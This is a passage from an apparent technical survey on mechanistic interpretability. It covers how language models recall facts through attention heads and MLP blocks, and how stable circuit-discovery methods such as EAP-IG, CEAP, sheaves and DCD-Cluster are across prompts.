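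| 23.22, "Rome" | 0.722 | 0.220 | 0.938 |
| 26.8, "Italy" | 0.963 | 0.109 | 1.072 |
| 26.8, "Rome" | 1.110 | 0.095 | 1.206 |

Head 26.8 favours the wrong answer, and the two heads together put Italy only 0.19 ahead of Rome. The components that raise all countries widen the gap, although they can't distinguish Italy from other countries by themselves. In the model's final ranking, Italy comes first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania has no particular connection to the Colosseum, so it presumably ranks so high because it is a country.

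Suppose the prompt asks for the city instead. In an example with invented numbers, the subject adds 2 points to both Italy and Rome, and the relation adds 1.5 points to every answer of the right type.

| | Italy | Rome | Albania | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From "country" | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Total when asked for the country** | **3.5** | **2** | **1.5** | **0** |
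| From "city" | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Total when asked for the city** | **2** | **3.5** | **0** | **1.5** |

In this simplified account, the subject's contribution is the same in both cases, and the relation determines whether the answer is Italy or Rome. The real model doesn't follow this pattern exactly. Subject head 17.2, for example, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city.

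Measuring only the logit difference between Italy and Albania would miss most of the relation's contribution, because the relation raises both logits. Chughtai and colleagues similarly criticize the original research on indirect object identification. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" shows how the model chooses between two names, but not how it works out that the next word should be a name.

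### The mix depends on the relation

Chughtai and colleagues tested how much each contribution matters by ablating its direct path to the logits and measuring the loss, which rises as the right answer becomes less probable. The table shows the increase in loss for six relations.

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
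| Plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| Has the capital city of | 67% | 206% | 91% | 223% |
| Is a professor at the university of | 128% | 503% | 79% | 714% |
| Plays in the league called the | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Ablating the relation heads raised the loss for countries from 0.51 to about 4.1, equivalent to the probability of the right answer falling from 60% to under 2%. Ablating them made little difference for macronutrients. Part of this variation may come from the number of heads in each class. The ten most important heads for sports are two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads, while those for countries are four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads.

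The model also relies on partly different heads for Michael Jordan and Roger Federer, even though the prompts differ only in the name. This is because some heads are much more specialised than others. Subject head 22.17 raises the model's score for "basketball" and no other sport, and pays less attention to athletes who play other sports. Head 13.31 is more general, acting as a relation head for both sports and countries.

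Source tokens also don't separate the subject from the relation cleanly, because information about the subject can move to the relation's words before a head attends to them. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked most of this movement in the Colosseum prompt, Italy dropped from first to sixteenth among the tokens that head 23.22 promoted based on the relation's words. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a relation head promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. With the movement blocked, it promoted much the same sports for every athlete.

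*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that when a prompt asks GPT-2 small for a country's capital, heads 9.8 and 10.0 carry the country's name to the final position. Head 10.0 can't convert a country into its capital, and it is active in many other tasks, so at least part of the conversion must happen elsewhere. The subject heads in Pythia-2.8B, by contrast, extract the attribute as they copy from the subject.

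### Relations that a linear map can decode

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one simple operation could stand in for everything the model does between reading the subject and giving the answer. For each relation, they approximated this computation as

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the model's internal state at the subject's last token, and o is its final state just before it predicts the answer. W is a matrix and b a fixed shift, both specific to the relation. The researchers estimated W and b from how o responds to small changes in s, averaged over eight examples. The constant β, which is the same for every relation, corrects for this method's tendency to underestimate how much o changes with s.

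They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, using only examples that the model got right. In 48% of the relations, the linear map gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For a company's chief executive, no linear method they tried, including this one, matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of dozens of companies.

Wording made much less difference. Across four ways of asking for a country's capital, the map matched the model on 84% to 87% of subjects. Across three ways of asking for a person's occupation, it matched on 41% to 46%. The differences between relations were similar in other models. GPT-J's results had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of GPT-2 XL and 0.71 with those of LLaMA-13B.

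There is only weak evidence for a sharp division in which models use one mechanism for about half of all relations and another for the rest. Chance agreement is more likely when a relation has only a few possible answers, such as sports, than when the answer could be almost any person's name. Hernandez and colleagues note that relations with especially easy or hard random baselines fall at the two ends of their results. They also suggest that the model may be unable to encode a large range of answers linearly in a single layer, in which case the number of answers would affect the mechanism as well as the rate of chance agreement.

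A second test suggests that the division is more gradual. Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards to find the change in the model's representation of Miles Davis that should make it answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Edits like this succeeded 81% of the time on average, while the map predicted the model's answer only 59% of the time. The map can therefore capture part of how a model handles a relation even where it predicts the answers poorly.

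### When the prompt contradicts memory

A prompt can also contain an answer that conflicts with the one the model learned. If the prompt includes the statement that the capital of England is Oslo, followed by a question about the capital, the model can either recall "London" or copy "Oslo".

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identifies one head that promotes the memorised capital and another that promotes the capital given in the prompt. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 switched 86% of memorised answers to the answer in the prompt. A negative multiplier makes the head suppress the memorised answer, so removing the head might not have the same effect. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer.

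Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced how recall from memory or copying from the prompt comes to dominate, and found places in the attention pattern that control the strength of each. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced their main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, including that heads specialise in one source or the other. Heads were much less specialised in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, so changing a single head may not be enough to switch that model from memory to the prompt.

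Hernandez and colleagues found that a memorised fact can still be present inside the model when the model copies a false answer from the prompt. They gave GPT-J 11,891 prompts that stated a falsehood twice, and the same number that stated it once and added the instruction "Repeat exactly". They then applied the relation's linear map to the model's internal representation of the subject at its last mention, to see which answer the map produced.

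| | True answer ranked first | True answer in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice, model's output | 2% | 41% |
| Falsehood stated twice, linear map | 54% | 71% |
| "Repeat exactly", model's output | 3% | 25% |
| "Repeat exactly", linear map | 63% | 78% |

The model almost never answered "London", but applying the map to the model's representation of the subject still gave the true answer in more than half of cases. The true answer also stayed in the model's top three more often when the bait was a repeated falsehood than when it was an instruction to repeat the falsehood.

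Recall and copying also produce different hidden states. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a linear classifier on models' hidden states and found that it could reliably predict whether an answer came mainly from the prompt or from memory. However, both processes might run on every prompt and vary only in strength.

### Swapping Dallas for Oakland

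Changing the subject of a prompt while keeping the rest of the wording fixed shows which parts of the model are specific to a fact. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, compared two prompts in Gemma-2 2B, one about the capital of the state containing Dallas and the other about the capital of the state containing Oakland. The answers are Austin and Sacramento.

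He selected 39 influential features from an attribution graph for the Dallas prompt. He then ran the model on short prompts that each varied one concept, and grouped the features by the words on which they were most active. Some respond to a concept such as Texas, some to a relationship, and others promote a particular next word.

Of the 39 features, 25 (64%) transferred to the Oakland prompt. Their average layer was 6.3, compared with 16.4 for the 14 that did not transfer. Groups for "capital", "containing" and "of" appeared in both prompts. Groups for Oakland and California replaced those for Dallas and Texas, and a group that promotes "Sacramento" replaced the one that promotes "Austin".

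The 14 failures are not evidence of a second mechanism, because a feature for Texas should be inactive when the prompt is about California. The model seems to follow the same steps with different content. But the 25 successes are also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they appear. The prompts share most of their words, so early features that respond to "capital" or "of" would be active in both, even if the model later used them differently. Birardi describes the result as a proof of concept, since it comes from a single pair of prompts and he did not intervene on the features.

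In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo have since added interventions, carrying out 45,596 entity swaps across four factual domains in the same model. In every domain, the groups had the effects expected from their labels. This makes the labels more credible, but it is less direct evidence that two prompts share a mechanism, because the model could combine correctly labelled groups in different ways.

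### Changing weights or different mechanisms?

A model might draw on the same contributions for every prompt and change only their weights, or it might use some contributions for only some prompts. The evidence favours changing weights for the relations that Chughtai and colleagues studied, because ablating any of the four contributions increased the loss for all eight relations they reported.

Whether a model recalls every fact in the same way depends on the level of description. The same four kinds of contribution recur across relations, but different heads supply them, as the basketball head shows. A contribution can also be so small that calling it part of a shared mechanism is barely informative. Leaving out the relation heads would barely affect a circuit for macronutrients, but it would make a circuit for countries fail.

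Prompts that contradict memory also fit the idea of changing weights, since the model can retain the true answer while copying the false one. The chief executive relation is a better candidate for a different mechanism, but the failure of a linear map doesn't show what the model does instead. Splitting the heads' outputs by source token on the chief executive prompts would test more directly whether the same four contributions still account for the answer.

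A model may also use a different mechanism when the answer appears in the subject's name, as with the city of the Sydney Opera House. It can copy "Sydney" and may not need to recall anything. Chughtai and colleagues expected the mechanism for such prompts to be substantially different and tried to exclude them, but their dataset summary still lists the Sydney Opera House as a subject for the city relation.

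## When are two measured circuits really different mechanisms?

Much of the evidence that a model changes its mechanism from prompt to prompt comes from comparing circuits measured on different prompts. But two measured circuits can differ even when the model used the same mechanism both times. The sample of prompts may be too small, or the faithfulness score may be misleading. Several circuits may also fit the same behaviour equally well, and very fine units may rarely recur across prompts.

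### Different samples of the same prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) measured how much EAP-IG circuits change when only the data change. They tested three tasks (IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They varied the data by drawing prompts at random with replacement from one dataset (bootstrapping), by generating new datasets, and by paraphrasing the prompts.

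| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard overlap, all results | IOI and greater-than only |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Fresh datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last column averages only the five combinations of model and task that have results for all three tests, because subject-verb agreement had no paraphrasing test. An overlap of 0.5 between the circuits for two templates means little by itself, because resampling the same prompts can produce the same overlap.

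Part of this instability comes from the size of the circuits. Across the settings that Méloux and colleagues compared, the IOI circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama had between three and twelve edges. Two six-edge circuits that differ in a single edge have an overlap of only 5/7, or 0.71. Some of the circuits also matched the model's predictions poorly. The bootstrap circuits for IOI in the base Llama model disagreed with the model's prediction 66% of the time, compared with 15% for circuits from fresh datasets. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a gap. The IOI prompts came partly from an existing dataset and partly from a generator, so the two tests may not have used the same kind of prompt.

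Paraphrasing gave the most stable circuits of the three tests by Méloux and colleagues, although Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that rephrasing a prompt can change its circuit dramatically. Both findings can be right, because Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If each paraphrased dataset contained a similar mix of wordings, the average would hide differences between the wordings.

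To find out where the noise comes from, Méloux and colleagues ablated the edges of GPT-2 small and measured each effect exactly. Across greater-than prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half the mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. So an edge's importance does vary from prompt to prompt, and EAP's estimates add more variation.

Averaging reduces this noise, but edges near the cutoff can still swap ranks. Suppose two edges have true mean scores of 1.00 and 0.95, and each score varies independently across prompts with a standard deviation of 1. In a sample of 100 prompts, the weaker edge has the higher average about 36% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this almost never happens. A real difference between two templates would not shrink this way, so one simple test is to add prompts and see whether it persists.

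### A less noisy way to score edges

Wu and colleagues traced part of the noise to the EAP-IG formula. EAP-IG and their own method, CEAP, both move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps:

EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σₖ gₖ

CEAP score = Σₖ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Here aₖ is the edge's activation at step k, and gₖ is the gradient there. EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, even at a step where the activation hardly moved. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved at that step. The C stands for conductance, an existing name for this quantity.

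The following case, adapted from their proof, has three steps and two edges whose effects add up.

| | Edge 1 | Edge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activation at each step | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Gradient at each step | 1, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| True effect on the result | 0.67 | 1 |
| EAP-IG score | 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 |
| CEAP score | 0.67 | 1 |

Edge 1 moves furthest at the step where its movement has no effect. EAP-IG doesn't account for this, so it ranks the edges in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues proved that conductance always ranks edges correctly when their effects are additive. The proof is relevant to language models because components add their outputs to the residual stream, but later layers also combine those outputs in ways the proof doesn't cover.

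The researchers tested CEAP on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each template in each sample, and compared the circuits. The CEAP circuits overlapped with each other about as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, or more. CEAP's advantage was therefore repeatability, since its circuits were not consistently more faithful.

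The differences between templates remained with the better method, CEAP, which Wu and colleagues used to find the two groups of subject-verb agreement templates in GPT-2 small. Sampling noise would have lowered the overlap within the groups as well as between them. Méloux and colleagues used a single template for this task, "The [noun]", and their bootstrap circuits for GPT-2 small were all identical.

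A plausible reason for the split is the position of the noun that controls the verb. In "The teachers the parent", that noun comes last. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", it comes near the beginning, so attention heads have to carry its number to the final word. This can't be the whole explanation, since the circuit from the teachers prompt worked fairly well on the senators prompt. The greater-than task doesn't split as sharply, and the circuits for most of its templates form a continuum with no clear boundaries.

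### Dividing by almost nothing

Even if a circuit is stable, its faithfulness can vary greatly from prompt to prompt. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − f|, where f is faithfulness, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Their most extreme case is sample 78, a prompt for GPT-2 small with the template "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]". They traced circuits of different sizes for this prompt alone. The circuit with 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but a larger one scored about 80, roughly 300 times worse. With a target size of 826 edges, the score was about 20, although most other prompts from the template scored well at that size.

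This happens because faithfulness divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, which is close to zero for prompts like sample 78. The effect here is the change in the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. If the model's effect were 0.001 and the circuit's were 0.021, unfaithfulness would be 20, although the circuit would be off by only 0.02. On a prompt where the model's effect is 0.4, the same error would give an unfaithfulness of 0.05.

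The data fit this explanation. Among prompts from the same template as sample 78, those with the weakest behaviour tended to have the worst unfaithfulness but the smallest absolute errors. The good score with 31 edges was probably luck, because even a bad circuit can happen to match the model on a single prompt.

A small denominator magnifies the error, but circuits of a fixed size also capture a smaller share of a weak behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that when a behaviour is stronger, the top-ranked edges contribute much more while the rest change little. They call this selective contribution scaling. Suppose the top 800 edges contribute 8 units on one prompt and the remaining edges contribute 2. On another prompt, where the behaviour is weaker, each group contributes 1. An 800-edge circuit then captures 80% of the behaviour on the first prompt and 50% on the second, even if the model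 uses the same mechanism on both.

If the model gives its answer a lower probability on one of two templates, circuits for that template will look worse for this reason alone. To compare the templates fairly, researchers need to match them on the strength of the behaviour or report the absolute error next to the ratio. This effect does not explain the failed transfer from the senators prompt to the teachers prompt, because Wu and colleagues reported the probability differences themselves.

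How researchers average the scores matters too. Suppose the full model has effects of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has effects of 3.6 and 0.5. The faithfulness scores are 0.9 and 5, which average 2.95. Dividing the circuit's total effect by the model's gives 4.1/4.1 = 1. Wu and colleagues prefer totals because they stop prompts with small effects from dominating the result. But totals also let errors in opposite directions cancel out, as they do here, so a circuit that is too strong on one template and too weak on another could look perfect. It is safest to calculate the totals separately for each template.

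### Ablation choices

The ablation method can change a circuit's score even when the circuit stays the same. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their IOI circuit when they replaced whole heads outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) replaced the edges outside the circuit instead, and the score rose to nearly 150%. BABA prompts also scored systematically higher than ABBA prompts.

Different kinds of ablation also measure different things. Replacing activations with zeros removes even the information common to all IOI prompts, such as that the next word should be a name, so the circuit has to include the parts that compute it. Replacing them with values from a similar prompt leaves that information in place. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ACDC, an older method that removes edges one by one, kept 353 edges on average for IOI when the replacement values came from other prompts. With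 zeros and the same threshold, it kept 2,195.

When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the embeddings, the circuit they found changed with the amount of noise. A comparison between two groups of prompts should therefore use the same ablation for both, and a corruption that removes the same information from each. Removing the same information is harder when the templates differ, because the changed word may play a different role in each sentence.

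Not every conclusion is this fragile. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with average values instead of zeros, and their conclusions still held.

### Several circuits for the same prompts

A more basic problem is that one set of prompts can have several good circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* studies sheaves, a strict kind of circuit that must do the task while every other edge carries zero. The researchers trained a switch for each edge of GPT-2 small so that the model could still do the task with as few edges as possible. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first result.

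For IOI this produced one sheaf with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges. Pairs of sheaves for eight other tasks overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Some of the variety remains without the penalty. Across 20 runs from random starting points with no penalty, the search found sheaves with 987 edges on average, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them. This figure exaggerates the disagreement, though. If each run had a 90% chance of finding any given edge of a true circuit, only 12% of those edges would appear in all 20 runs.

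The variety also depends on how strict the search is. Getting IOI right only requires ranking "Mary" above "John", and many different subgraphs can do that. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.06 when they only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

Méloux and colleagues also found that the variety was limited. They produced 330 greater-than circuits for GPT-2 small by varying the data, the scoring method and several other settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, but just seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

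A subgraph that works alone may also not be what the model normally relies on. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes the alternatives as active during normal operation, but when the researchers removed the first IOI sheaf from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remained. The model could not simply switch to the second sheaf, either because that sheaf needs the 96 edges it shares with the first or because the other edges left in the model interfere with it.

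The smallest sheaf for IOI shows how far a working subgraph can be from the model's usual method. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the content that head 10.7 copies, and from that head to the output. This path alone is right on 86.7% of prompts. But head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which work against the right answer in the full model. With its other inputs cut off, the head probably attends to all words about equally. It would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. If so, the path gets the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use.

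At first these three edges looked indispensable. When the researchers excluded them, they found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy on ABBA and BABA prompts together, but they did find small working sheaves for each name order separately. The model may have a separate mechanism for each order, or the task may just be easier with only one order. Copying the first name gives the right answer on every ABBA prompt, and a search for any subgraph that works could return one that uses such a shortcut.

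Low overlap between the circuits for two groups of prompts, X and Y, therefore has two possible explanations. The model may use route P for X and route Q for Y, or both routes may work on both groups and the search happened to pick P for X and Q for Y. Overlap can't distinguish between these explanations, but two other tests can.

| | Both routes work on both groups | P works only on X, Q only on Y |
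|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the two measured circuits | Low | Low |
| Running P's circuit on Y | Succeeds | Fails |
| Removing P from the full model | Similar effect on X and Y | Harms X and spares Y |

Running a circuit on the other group is a useful test but can mislead. The circuit may succeed because the ablation removes signals that would have interfered with it, as in S2 hacking. It may also fail because it was a poor circuit to begin with. Removing P from the full model is a more direct test, because everything else keeps working as usual.

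Having several possible circuits also doesn't explain why measured circuits would group by template. If the search picked among equally good circuits at random, circuits measured on the same template would be no more alike than circuits measured on different templates. A deterministic search could still select P on one template and Q on another because their scores differ slightly, but then each circuit should work on both templates.

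### Whole blocks or single neurons

Li and Subramani measured how much the size of a circuit's units matters. In five models with two to four billion parameters, they traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with individual MLP neurons.

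Each example's circuit contained the top 10% of units. For each task, the researchers listed the units that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the examples. They then measured what they call reuse, the share of each circuit that was on this list. Under EAP-IG, median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6% for heads and blocks but 3.9% for neurons.

The high figure partly reflects how few MLP blocks there are. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% of these units has about 23 members. In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of EAP-IG circuits. If two circuits each contain 22 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 18, whatever the prompts are about. Reuse was also lower under a stricter standard that counted only units appearing in every example of a task. These units made up 38.5% of a circuit on average.

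The low figure doesn't prove that every prompt has its own mechanism either. In a model with 229,376 neurons, an example's circuit has about 23,000, and 3.9% reuse means that only about 900 of those recur in half of the examples. Many of the others may carry content specific to the prompt, as the features for Texas and California did in Birardi's comparison of two state capitals. Noise in the scores of individual neurons would also reduce reuse.

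Frequent reuse is not the same as importance. To measure importance, Li and Subramani ablated the recurring units and compared the damage with that from ablating a random set of the same size and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the recurring units) / normal accuracy

If a model normally gets 90% of answers right, 72% with a random set of units removed, and 27% with the recurring units removed, necessity is (72 − 27)/90 = 0.5. For most tasks, removing the recurring neurons had a clear effect by this measure, often larger than removing the recurring heads and blocks. For Boolean logic, the recurring heads and blocks made up most of each circuit, but removing them lowered accuracy little more than removing a random set did.

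Neuron overlap between prompts in different groups is best judged against the overlap between prompts in the same group. If both are about 4%, the low overlap isn't evidence that the groups use different mechanisms.

### When two methods disagree

Li and Subramani also traced every circuit with a second attribution method, relevance patching (RelP). It works like EAP-IG but replaces the gradient with a signal that starts at the output and divides credit among earlier parts of the model, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. Reuse from one example to the next was similar to that found with EAP-IG, at 78.4% for heads and blocks and 4.5% for neurons.

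However, the two methods found different circuits for the same task in the same model, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23 between their sets of heads and blocks. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method made more difference than changing the task. The two methods' scores on the same example were also only weakly correlated, at 0.36.

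Each method favours certain parts of the model. EAP-IG selected more units from early layers than RelP did. For every task, it also put many MLP blocks in the Gemma circuits, which raises the overlap between tasks. Two EAP-IG circuits can therefore be similar because of what EAP-IG tends to select.

Settings within one method can matter as much. For greater-than prompts in the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues varied how EAP-IG averaged the scores and which replacement values it used. One combination gave a circuit with 28 edges and another gave one with 10, and the two shared only three edges. Both disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so neither is preferable on accuracy. Their similar comparison for IOI is less informative, because circuits that match the model poorly can differ for many reasons. The two IOI circuits shared one edge and disagreed with the model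 on 69% of prompts.

### Checks for a claimed difference

Suppose researchers suspect that a model uses different mechanisms for two groups of prompts, X and Y. Four checks would rule out most other explanations.

1. A resampling baseline. Draw many samples from X alone, find a circuit for each, and measure the overlap between them. Do the same for Y. The overlap between X and Y should be clearly lower than both. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 resamples, and an average overlap above 0.8 before anyone calls a circuit stable. Of their eight bootstrap results with published averages, only one passed.
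2. A random-split control. Pool the prompts, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compare the circuits for the two halves. Repeat this many times. If random halves differ as much as X and Y do, there is nothing special about the division into X and Y.
3. A second attribution method. The two methods don't have to select the same edges, but both should separate X from Y.
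4. An intervention that works on one group and fails on the other. Removing the parts specific to X should harm X and leave Y mostly intact, and the reverse should hold for the parts specific to Y. Testing both directions matters because the model may simply be less sure of its answers on X, in which case almost any damage would harm X more. Removing random parts of the same size gives a further control.

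The split by name order in GPT-2 small does well on the third check, since Franco and colleagues and Ge and colleagues found a similar contrast with different methods. It is weakest on the fourth check, because neither study removed the "second item" signal. The evidence on arithmetic is stronger there. Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for one heuristic at a time, and this generally harmed the calculations that fitted the heuristic more than it harmed the others.

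## How can prompts be grouped by the mechanism they use?

The four checks above start with two groups of prompts that researchers already suspect the model handles differently. Often nobody knows in advance where the boundary lies, or whether there is one. Researchers can then look for groups in the model's internal activity:

1. Describe each prompt by what happens inside the model, for example with a list of edge scores.
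2. Measure how far apart the descriptions are.
3. Cluster the prompts, so that those with similar descriptions end up together.
4. Find a circuit for each cluster.
5. Test every circuit on held-out prompts from every cluster.

The last step is essential because a clustering algorithm returns clusters whether or not the prompts fall into natural groups. If the clusters match mechanisms, each circuit should be faithful on its own cluster and fail on at least some of the others. If every circuit is faithful on every cluster, the clusters probably reflect something other than mechanism.

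### How DCD-Cluster works

Rai and colleagues call this approach data-driven circuit discovery (DCD), and their version of it DCD-Cluster. It works as follows:

1. Score every edge on every prompt with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. Mark these edges 1 and the rest 0.
3. Reduce each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts vary most.
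4. Cluster the prompts with k-means. This algorithm starts with K points as cluster centres, assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until the assignments settle.
5. Find a circuit for each cluster from the average edge scores of its prompts.

The table shows the second step for four prompts and five edges, with invented scores.

| Prompt | a | b | c | d | e | Edges kept |
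|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.03 | a, c, d |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 | a, c, d |
| 3 | 0.02 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 0.03 | −2.95 | b, c, e |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.90 | −2.08 | b, c, d, e |

On prompt 1, edges a, c and d account for 9.95 of the total score of 10, so b and e are dropped. Prompt 2 keeps the same edges, although its scores are about half as large. Prompts 3 and 4 differ only in edge d, while prompt 1 differs from prompt 3 in four edges and from prompt 4 in three. K-means with two clusters therefore groups prompt 1 with prompt 2 and prompt 3 with prompt 4.

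Marking edges as 1 or 0 removes differences in the size of the scores, but it may not remove every effect of how strongly the model favours its answer. When a behaviour is weak, the top edges tend to account for a smaller share of it, so it could take more edges to reach 99%. The choice of distance could make this worse. Rai and colleagues say they used Jaccard distance, which adjusts for the number of edges in each list, but standard k-means uses straight-line distance, which does not. Two prompts that share a mechanism could then land in different clusters because the model favours its answer more strongly on one prompt than on the other.

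### Choosing the number of clusters

Someone also has to choose K, the number of clusters. The prompts always lie closer to their cluster centres when there are more clusters, so a tight fit alone is no guide. The gap statistic compares the fit with what random data would give:

Gap(K) = average of log W(K) over random datasets − log W(K) for the real data

W(K) is the total spread of the prompts within their clusters. Rai and colleagues tried every K from 2 to 20 and generated 20 random datasets for comparison. They chose the smallest K whose gap is at least the gap for K + 1 minus a margin for sampling error. For example, suppose the gaps for two, three and four clusters are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.82, and the margin is 0.05. They would reject two clusters, because 0.50 is less than 0.80 − 0.05, and choose three, because 0.80 is more than 0.82 − 0.05.

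The number of clusters was unstable in practice, so it is not a count of the model's mechanisms. For one GPT-2 small dataset, four versions of the clustering step gave 6, 7, 7 and 12 clusters. When Rai and colleagues clustered prompts from only two or three variants of a task, the gap statistic typically gave about ten clusters. For a Llama dataset with ten variants of entity binding, it gave two.

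For their tests within a single task, Rai and colleagues set K, the number of groups, to the number of variants in the dataset. They did not give the algorithm each prompt's variant. They call this value of K an oracle choice because a researcher with an unfamiliar dataset would not know the number of variants.

### What the clusters contained

In the first test, which mixed different tasks, Rai and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 1,000 prompts, drawn evenly from three variants of IOI and three of sequence completion. They used the gap statistic to choose the number of clusters, which came to seven. Four contained only IOI prompts, and three contained only sequence completion prompts. The sequence completion circuits had high faithfulness on sequence completion prompts and almost none on nearly all IOI prompts, while the IOI circuits showed the reverse. As a control, the researchers split the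 same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes, and the circuits from these groups worked on both tasks.

Mixtures of three tasks in Qwen and four in Llama also produced clusters with one task each. But tasks are easy to separate, since they differ in vocabulary and format as well as mechanism. Differences within a task were harder to see in these mixtures. In GPT-2 small, two clusters consisted of IOI prompts with letters instead of names, but only one of the two circuits worked best on such prompts. For Llama, the paper's appendix contradicts itself on whether questions about the first and eighth of eight boxes share a cluster. Whether they do matters because neither variant's circuit worked on the other in the earlier transfer test.

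With K fixed in advance, DCD-Cluster separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity binding prompts fell into clusters made up mostly of prompts from their own variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The main exceptions were Qwen's prompts about the third and fourth boxes, which were spread over several clusters.

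The circuits from these clusters differed less clearly. In four of the seven pairs, they formed two blocks, with different circuits faithful on different variants. A fifth pair showed a weaker, lopsided version of this pattern. Random splits produced a boundary in two of the seven pairs, and with so few pairs, the difference between four and two could be due to chance. In the other 129 pairs, the circuits from DCD-Cluster did not consistently show more structure than those from random splits.

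Comparing the clusters with the transfer results shows why a clean separation is not enough.

| Variants | Model | Do the clusters separate them? | Do their circuits transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with names or with letters | All three | Yes, exactly | Neither way |
| Sequence completion with three lengths of pattern | Qwen | No | Both ways |
| Sums of two or three numbers | Llama | Yes, exactly | Both ways |
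| Box lists with commas or full stops | Llama and Qwen | No | One way |

In Llama, prompts with two-number and three-number sums fell into separate clusters, even though the difference in their edge scores did not affect whether a circuit worked. Rai and colleagues therefore treat clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms.

In GPT-2 small, most ABBA prompts fell into one cluster and most BABA prompts into another, while in Qwen and Llama the two name orders shared a cluster. Franco and colleagues had also found a split by name order in GPT-2 small, using a different circuit-tracing method.

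### Circuits for single prompts

Franco and colleagues clustered circuits that they had already traced for each prompt. Unlike edge scores, these circuits also include the signals. They used hierarchical clustering, which usually starts with every prompt on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. The result is a tree, and researchers choose the number of clusters afterwards by deciding where to cut it.

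Both approaches depend on measuring one prompt at a time, which is difficult with attribution scores. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt. It first applied EAP-IG to individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The resulting 1,000-edge circuits recovered, on average, less than half of the model's performance on the prompt. A circuit of the same size built from averaged scores recovered about 65% of performance on the whole dataset.

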